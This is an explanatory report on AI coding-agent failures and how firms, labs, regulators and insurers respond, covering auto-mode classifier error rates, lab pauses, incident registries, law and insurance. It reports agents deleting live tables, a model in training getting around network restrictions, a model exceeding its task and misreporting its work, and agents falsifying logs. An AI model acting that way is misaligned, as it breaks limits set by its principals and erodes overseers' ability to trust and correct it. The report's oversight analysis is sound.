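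In one reported case, three developers at an unnamed organisation had turned off their AI agents' approval prompts on machines that could reach live databases. During debugging, two of the agents each deleted a table in a live system. Both were temporary tables that the developer using the agent had just created and planned to rebuild, so the organisation reasonably decided that no incident had occurred. But nothing in the set-up would have stopped the agents from deleting an important table.

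Salomon and colleagues propose a record of the arrangement itself. It would stay open until somebody narrowed the agent's authority, added a check or formally accepted the risk for a limited period, and then tested the result. Adding an alert for the delete command wouldn't be enough to close it, because the agent could use the same access to cause a different kind of harm in the next task. At Tarnfield, such a record would have stayed open after the near miss.

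One objection is that nearly every agent has some unnecessary access, so a firm's list could become too long to work through. The proposal limits the list to lasting arrangements where an expected task could have a serious effect and the agent exceeds its instructions, lacks a required check or leaves too little evidence. Deciding what qualifies still takes some judgement. Nobody has tested whether such records reduce harm, outsiders can't check the anonymous case, and all three authors work for a company that makes security products for coding agents. The central point doesn't depend on how common the case is, because a log limited to harmful events would not include it.

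### Auto mode and its error rates

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an automatic check. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without this check, because reading changes nothing and programmers can review and undo the edits. Auto mode sends other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each one.

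The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reasons about the action at length before deciding again. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. The agent's explanations therefore can't sway its decision, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user.

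This design would probably have had trouble flagging the danger in Tarnfield's tests. A plain command to run them looks harmless, and the classifier doesn't receive the contents of a settings file that the agent has read. It would have had a better chance if the command itself had named the live database, as the command the programmer refused did.

Anthropic published the classifier's error rates on three sets of actions. "Overeager" actions are real actions in which the agent exceeded what the user had authorised.

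| Test set | Number | Error | After the quick decision | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. If a firm's agents took 100,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, auto mode would block about 400 harmless actions at these rates. Those blocks would cause fairly little disruption, because the agent can usually find another way without a person's help.

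The misses are more serious. Each dangerous action has a 17% chance of getting through, so if the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten gets through is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. A firm that couldn't survive a single deletion therefore needs another safeguard.

The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions. Its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%, so the chance of at least one miss in ten could be anywhere from roughly 60% to 97%. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because it includes only those that an employee refused or somebody flagged later.

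In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't asked it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode is much safer than having no prompts, but arguably worse than a person who reads every request carefully. For a firm, the relevant comparison is with how its own staff behave, and many users approve requests without reading them.

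### Making harm recoverable

A firm can prepare to recover its data without predicting which mistake will destroy it. But the backup has to be stored where the agent can't reach it, unlike the backups that PocketOS lost. Staff also need to know that they can restore the data, as the confusion over Replit's rollback feature showed.

A backup that nobody has tried to restore may not work. In January 2017 an engineer at the software company GitLab accidentally deleted a live database, and staff then discovered that none of their five backup and copying methods was working properly. They recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer had happened to make six hours earlier. To test a backup, a firm restores it on a spare machine and checks that the data is complete and recent.

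With delayed deletion, the system hides deleted data for a set period before erasing it. This can save the orders placed since the last backup. It takes up storage, keeps personal data longer, and fails if the agent also has permission to erase the hidden data. Recovery also takes time. Tarnfield's tests rebuild an empty order table, so customers would have gone on placing orders in it overnight, and somebody would have had to merge it with the recovered table.

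An agent may make a failure worse while the firm is still responding to it. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then take further actions based on it. A firm should therefore cut off the agent's access before restoring anything.

### Written rules that outlast their purpose

Adding a line to an agent's instructions is a tempting response to any mistake because it takes only a minute. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) cites a survey of 99 practitioners in which 78% of developers had changed their rules to correct AI errors, most often by adding prohibitions. He studied what became of such rules in his own repository, where three agent tools helped him manage job applications, language study and deadlines.

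He recorded 118 agent failures, nearly all between 4 September and 15 October 2026. He responded to 23 with a written rule and to 38 with code, such as a program that rejects a faulty change. In the other 57 cases, he only corrected the document or record. The same kind of failure happened again in 39 cases. In eight, at least a week passed without a recurrence. For the other 71, it was too early to tell or the records contained no evidence.

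The most common failure, with 48 cases, was documentation that had become false as the files around it changed. Of these, 35 came from two audits on a single day, so the count partly reflects how hard he looked. Each automatic check he added stopped one kind of outdated statement, but another kind appeared within one to nine days.

Rules can also become unnecessary when a newer model stops making the mistake. To test this, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi repeated each of five old tasks in copies of the repository, three times with its fix and three times without. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the tasks. In one, it added a new skill but did not update the number of skills stated elsewhere in the documentation. It made this mistake in all three runs without the fix and in neither of the two completed runs with the fix, an automatic check. The other three failures never occurred, with or without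 their fixes.

That is weak evidence that the rules had gone out of date. Only one of those three tests removed a written rule, an instruction to read the newest log entry first. The other two removed a code check or a block on a dangerous command. Three runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 56%, and the original mistakes involved different models. In another test, an older model overestimated how long jobs would take in two of three runs with a rule against it and in two of three runs without one, so some rules may not work even when they are new.

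The rules grew from 4,921 words to 15,122 in 41 days, even though he cut them by about a third along the way. He recommends noting which model made each rule necessary and repeating the old task after an upgrade. His 30 main test runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

The study covered one person's repository, and he wrote most of the fixes, chose the tests and settled disagreements about how to classify the failures. It leaves out mistakes he corrected in conversation without recording them. A company with many programmers might add rules faster, and each programmer might hesitate to delete a rule somebody else had written, but the study can't show whether either happens.

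### When restrictions stop useful work

Restrictions also block harmless work. In the same repository, a program meant to block dangerous commands stopped an edit that only quoted one, but missed a real command that included an extra option. Another rule required agents to postpone nonessential work when a deadline was close. It stopped seven of the 30 main test runs because old deadlines in the copied files looked imminent.

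People may remove a restriction that annoys them. Salomon and colleagues describe three developers who had turned off approval prompts because the interruptions slowed them down. A strict rule can therefore leave a firm with less protection than a moderate one.

Tarnfield could avoid this by showing prompts only for dangerous tasks. If each prompt costs $2 of a programmer's time, prompting for all of the year's 2,000 tasks would cost $4,000, while prompting for only the 20 that ran the tests with the live password would cost $40. Either approach would include a prompt for the task that wiped the orders, but a programmer is much more likely to read 20 prompts than 2,000. However, Tarnfield would have to identify those 20 tasks beforehand, which is difficult.

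### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

An organisation can also stop using or developing an agent until it has fixed the problem. This can be hard for a deployer. If Tarnfield switched its agent off, somebody would have to count the stock by hand. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 mainly affected training, testing and new releases, so customers could keep using existing models.

After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided job by job what could safely resume. It also paused some training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a large reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. OpenAI hasn't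 put a figure on the "great cost" it reported, but experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for several weeks and briefly paused its internal tests. It had resumed both by 31 August, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. By then it had a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person, and it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work. It also asked outside testers to keep test machines offline by default and to check their configuration before each test. Some training environments stayed suspended until staff could review them or improve detection, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic frena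 las evaluaciones externas de IA tras incidentes de ciberseguridad* (2026).

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Before resuming on 1 October, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, repaired the weaknesses they found, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also barred internet access.

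OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after tests in which the model sometimes exceeded its authorised task without asking and misreported what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that safety always involves "a trade-off". OpenAI had to weigh the model's persistence on difficult jobs, which makes it more useful, against the risk that it would look for a way around its restrictions rather than give up.

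In November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had separately held back the general release of some new models until it could detect misuse better. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that smaller-scale research will continue and that Anthropic may extend the delay.

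### Whether the pauses show learning

The best evidence of learning is that OpenAI detected problems faster. It took about seven weeks to understand the signs that preceded the Hugging Face attack, but its monitors flagged the September escape within 15 minutes. The two cases differ in scale, so better monitoring may not explain all of the improvement. OpenAI also used the September pause to find and repair weaknesses, and it gave up a planned release. Anthropic's November delay suggests that a company can act before an incident forces it to.

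But most of the pauses came after agents had entered other organisations' systems. The September escape happened 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large training run under stricter requirements, so the new controls did not reliably keep agents offline. The shutdown also came more than two hours after the alert, which is a long delay for software that can take many actions a minute.

The companies decided when to stop, what to fix and when to resume. In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if it couldn't control a model's capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards,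 but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Amodei argues that voluntary commitments aren't enough and wants regulators to have the power to stop unsafe training or deployment. Companies can learn from their failures without such a regulator, and OpenAI's September response suggests that it did. But a company that judges its own repairs may resume work too early, particularly when its competitors haven't paused.

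## Incident reporting, law and insurance

When a firm repairs its own systems after a failure, other firms can learn from the failure only if it tells them. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington narrowly missed a mountain. The airline quickly warned its own crews but did not inform other airlines, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*. Six weeks later, TWA Flight 514 hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

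### Confidential reports in aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme in May 1975 and promised not to punish most people who used it. After six months it had received no reports, according to the pilots' association AOPA. The airline pilots' union said that pilots would not confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began receiving the reports instead. The scheme is now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

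NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the Aviation Safety Reporting System works. Suppose a pilot misreads a chart, flies at the wrong altitude and sends NASA a report within ten days. Two analysts read the report within five working days and may phone him with questions. They return the strip of the form with his name on it, which he keeps as proof that he reported, and eventually destroy the original report. If the FAA learns of the error another way, it can still find that he broke a rule, but it won't fine him or suspend his licence.

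This protection applies only if the error was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also have found no other violation by the pilot in the previous five years. The waiver covers only the FAA's own penalties, so it doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing.

By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, or about one alert for every 278 reports. It can't order anyone to fix a problem, so it sends each alert to an organisation with the authority to act. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather.

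These reports can show that a hazard exists, but the FAA advises against using them to judge how common it is or whether it is growing. Many people never report, and some report mainly to protect themselves. The number of reports also depends on the amount of flying. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the airline fleet.

NASA once tried to measure event rates with a separate survey. The ideal sample would have come from a list of every flight, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009). The team couldn't sample flights directly, so it sampled pilots and asked them to recall events. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports the assessment's conclusion that nobody should use the results to measure rates or trends. AI developers have an advantage because their usage records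 already contain something close to a complete list of uses.

### Looking for signals in drug reports

After thalidomide, governments began systematically collecting doctors' suspicions about medicines. Ten countries joined the World Health Organization's monitoring programme in 1968, and 165 belonged to it by 2019, according to *WHODrug*. Britain's Yellow Card scheme asks doctors to report unexpected reactions and legally requires drug companies to do so, as *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries* explains. The scheme receives reports of only about 10% of serious reactions and 2% to 4% of others, according to an estimate in *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals*.

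Drug agencies rarely know how many people took a drug and under what conditions, so they can't turn these reports into rates. They can still ask whether one kind of reaction makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) answers that question. If a drug has *a* reports of the reaction and *b* of anything else, and all other drugs have *c* and *d*, then

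PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)].

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, tried this on 15 new drugs in the Yellow Card database. They counted a result as a signal if it had at least three cases, a proportional reporting ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4, which chance alone would produce roughly one time in 20. The method reduced a very large number of reports to 481 signals. Of these, 70% were already known reactions and 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses. The remaining 17%, about 82 signals, needed further investigation and were few enough for specialists to examine.

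### The ratio applied to agents

Suppose a registry holds 100 reports about one agent, 20 of which concern deleted data, and 600 reports about all other agents, 30 of which concern deleted data. The ratio is 0.20 / 0.05 = 4. This ratio, the 20 cases and the chi-squared value of about 29 easily meet the three criteria.

Deletion is thus four times as prominent in this agent's reports as in the others', which is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the agent deletes data four times as often. The table also includes the number of tasks, which a registry wouldn't normally know.

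| | This agent | All other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of deletion | 20 | 30 |
| All reports | 100 | 600 |
| Share about deletion | 20% | 5% |
| Tasks done | 10 million | 5 million |
| Deletion reports per million tasks | 2 | 6 |

Users of this agent reported deletion only a third as often per task. Deletion makes up a large share of the agent's reports because users made very few complaints about anything else.

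Differences in use and news coverage can also raise the ratio. If programmers use this agent on databases while other agents mostly write emails, it will have more reports of deletion even if it is no more error-prone. If a widely read story prompted 20 more of the agent's users to report old deletions, the ratio would rise to 6.7 without any change in the agent. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* points out that media attention and duplicate reports distort drug data in the same way.

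Under-reporting does not change the ratio if it affects all failures equally. If people report only a tenth of failures of every kind, for example, all four numbers shrink by the same factor. The ratio becomes misleading when users of one agent are more inclined than others to report deletions in particular.

A more serious weakness for AI is that comparing products can't reveal a hazard they all share. If deletion made up 20% of every agent's reports, each agent's ratio would be 1. In the rebuilt incidents, the situation explained far more of the variation in harm than the choice of model did, so a registry should also compare situations. Suppose that 80 of the same 700 reports come from firms whose tests share a database with the live site, and that 40 of those 80 concern deletion, compared with 10 of the other 620. The ratio for a shared database is then 0.50 / 0.016, or about 31.

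That comparison would be possible only if the reports recorded whether the database was shared. A useful AI report would therefore need to record the agent and model version, the kind of task, the permissions, the harm and any known hazard in the firm's own systems. Reporters would have to use the same categories, and the registry would have to merge duplicates. To calculate rates, the registry would also need developers or deployers to supply the number of comparable tasks, which the existing registry of agent incidents lacks.

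### What reporting on AI still lacks

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no standard system for classifying AI incidents and no widely used system for collecting near misses. Definitions differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts events that nearly caused harm, while the definitions of the OECD and the EU's AI Act generally require actual harm. Tarnfield's near miss, in which a programmer refused to let the agent run the tests on the live database, could therefore qualify for one collection but not another.

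They also ask when one incident ends and another begins. If an agent sends 100 documents to the wrong customers at 100 firms, one registry might record a single faulty model and another might record 100 incidents. Neither would be wrong, but comparing their totals would be misleading.

Using different classification methods does less harm than using different definitions. One registry can label a case by both its cause and its damage, and Sidhu and colleagues think several sets of labels may be useful together. A legal definition is harder to work around because it determines who has to report. Even the draft form that the European Commission published leaves basic terms open. For example, an incident's "end date" could mean the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

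Automatic monitoring won't fill these gaps by itself. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. They also found little research on how to help members of the public report failures caused by systems they don't understand.

### Who must report under the new laws

The EU, California and New York each require some incident reports. The EU's AI Act uses the term "provider" for the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market, which is usually the developer.

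| Law | Who reports, and what | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers report serious incidents | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model providers report serious incidents | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay |
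| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models report critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models report critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

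Under the EU law, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. For high-risk systems, the reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

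The EU's 2026 Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues note that these duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

That postponement did not cover general-purpose models, the large models that companies adapt for many uses. Since August 2025, the reporting duty has applied to new general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. It requires reports "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, such as the theft of its weights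 (the numbers that make up the model).

California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York has adopted the same list:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
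- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth category can apply before anyone is hurt, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke deception. The first three would not apply to the OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal, because nobody was physically injured. The agents that falsified their logs at OpenAI might fall into the fourth, but lawyers could argue about whether that behaviour raised the risk of catastrophe. Illinois has added an audit requirement, which can uncover a weakness before any incident occurs.

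### What reaches an ordinary firm

None of these AI laws would have required Tarnfield to report its lost orders. The company doesn't train frontier models, and a coding agent that repairs a website isn't in the EU's high-risk class. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as "AI systems" under the Act but become high-risk only when they are safety components of certain products or are intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice.

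The answer could change with the task. Employment is another listed area, so an agent that Tarnfield used to rank job applicants would probably be high-risk. If the agent unlawfully rejected older applicants, the provider might have to report a serious incident once the postponed rules apply. Tarnfield would be the provider if it had built the agent itself.

The EU's older General Data Protection Regulation may matter more. It counts accidental loss of personal data as a breach, and customer orders contain names and addresses. A firm it covers has 72 hours to notify its data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If Tarnfield restored every order the same morning, it might only need to keep an internal record. American state laws on data breaches mostly concern information that an unauthorised person has obtained, so a deletion alone usually wouldn't trigger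 them.

### Who is liable

A deployer is usually responsible to its customers for what its agent does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026 similarly bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault.

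Whether Tarnfield can recover its own losses from the agent's developer depends first on the contract between them. Business software terms commonly exclude lost data and cap the developer's liability at one year's fees. If Tarnfield pays $6,000 a year and the deletion costs it $40,000, this cap leaves it with at least $34,000 of the loss, even if the developer was at fault. A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher cap, but a firm with 80 employees probably can't.

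Product liability law offers Tarnfield little help. The EU's revised directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets people claim for defects without proving negligence. It covers individuals rather than companies and excludes data used for professional purposes, so either limit would bar a claim for the lost orders. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

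Several companies may have contributed to one failure. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem and argue that making providers disclose information doesn't solve it. In Tarnfield's case, one company built the model, perhaps another built the agent, and a programmer at Tarnfield left the settings file pointing at the live shop. A court would need the logs and the settings to divide the blame. The developer could reasonably say it couldn't have known about the settings file, while Tarnfield could say a careful agent would have checked where the tests would run.

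### How insurers treat losses from agents

Many policies don't mention AI, so the insurer and the customer are left to argue about old wording after a loss. American general liability insurance mainly pays when a business injures other people or damages their physical property. The standard policy wording doesn't count electronic data as physical property, so the insurance wouldn't pay for Tarnfield's lost orders, whether or not an agent had deleted them.

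Insurers have also begun to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI, which could include losses in which an agent played only a part. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. Because insurers choose whether to add such clauses, two firms with the same agent may have very different cover.

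Cyber insurance is the most likely type to pay for restoring data, but its terms also vary. Some policies pay only after a break-in, while others also cover accidental system failures or staff mistakes. Tarnfield's agent used a valid password to do its ordinary work, so a policy that covers only break-ins would probably pay nothing. Before switching on auto-approve, the director could ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers accidental deletion by an agent.

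A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay if an AI tool performs worse than the insurer initially expected. A payout requires a measurement of how well the tool worked at the start, which many deployers don't have. The policy also wouldn't necessarily help a firm whose agent had always been unreliable.

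Insurers have good reasons to be cautious. Suppose an agent causes a $200,000 loss at between 0.1% and 3% of the firms using one each year. The expected annual cost per firm would be between $200 and $6,000, and an insurer that doesn't know how many firms use agents can't narrow that range. Many firms may also have losses at the same time. An insurer covering 1,000 such firms might expect ten losses a year at a rate of 1%, or $2 million. If a faulty update to a shared model caused losses at all of them, the insurer would owe $200 million.

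Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI from their policies, and to require the leading AI companies to carry explicit cover when they sell to the government. They also argue that outside audits would let insurers check that a company has the safeguards it describes. Two of the contributors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which would gain from a larger market for AI insurance. The argument for clear policy wording is still sound, because a firm that knows it has no cover can keep better backups or limit the agent's permissions.

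### The case for and against mandatory reporting

The best argument for compulsory reporting is that a firm that publishes its failures usually gains little and looks worse than competitors that hide theirs. Requiring every firm to report removes that disadvantage. It would also set a deadline for disclosure in cases such as the Medicare and Indian ones, where the affected organisations depended on a developer choosing to tell them.

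Some advocates want reporting to cover every incident and near miss, because harms that look trivial individually can be serious together. Sidhu and colleagues weigh this benefit against the extra work for reporters and authorities. Tarnfield's programmers, for example, might refuse dozens of approval prompts, most of them for harmless actions. If the law required them to report near misses, they would have to work out which refusals counted, and a cautious firm might report them all.

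People also have to read the reports. NASA received about 408 per working day in 2023. If two analysts each spent ten minutes on every report, screening would take 136 staff hours a day, or 17 full-time people. If 100,000 firms each sent one AI report a month, screening them the same way would take about 190 people, not counting any investigation. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments can easily supply the technical expertise that overseeing agents requires.

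Firms also worry that a report will become evidence against them. The aviation system deals with this by separating the people who learn from errors from the people who punish them, but an agent registry couldn't simply copy that arrangement. Pilots report partly because they could lose their licences, a threat Tarnfield doesn't face. It is more afraid of lawsuits from its customers, so a regulator's promise not to fine it would be a weak incentive. Legislators could bar the use of near-miss reports in lawsuits while leaving customers free to use the firm's original logs. This would reduce the legal risk of reporting without depriving anyone of compensation.

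A reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for failures. If the deadline for reporting starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, a company that doesn't monitor its systems may never have anything to report. Reporting laws therefore work better if they also require companies to keep basic logs and review them.

Britain requires drug companies to report suspected side effects and invites doctors to do so voluntarily, which would be a reasonable division for agents too. The law could require developers and large deployers to report serious harm and any unauthorised access to somebody else's systems. Smaller firms could report near misses confidentially to a body with no power to punish them. The voluntary part needs the most care, because the FAA's first reporting scheme promised leniency and still received no reports.
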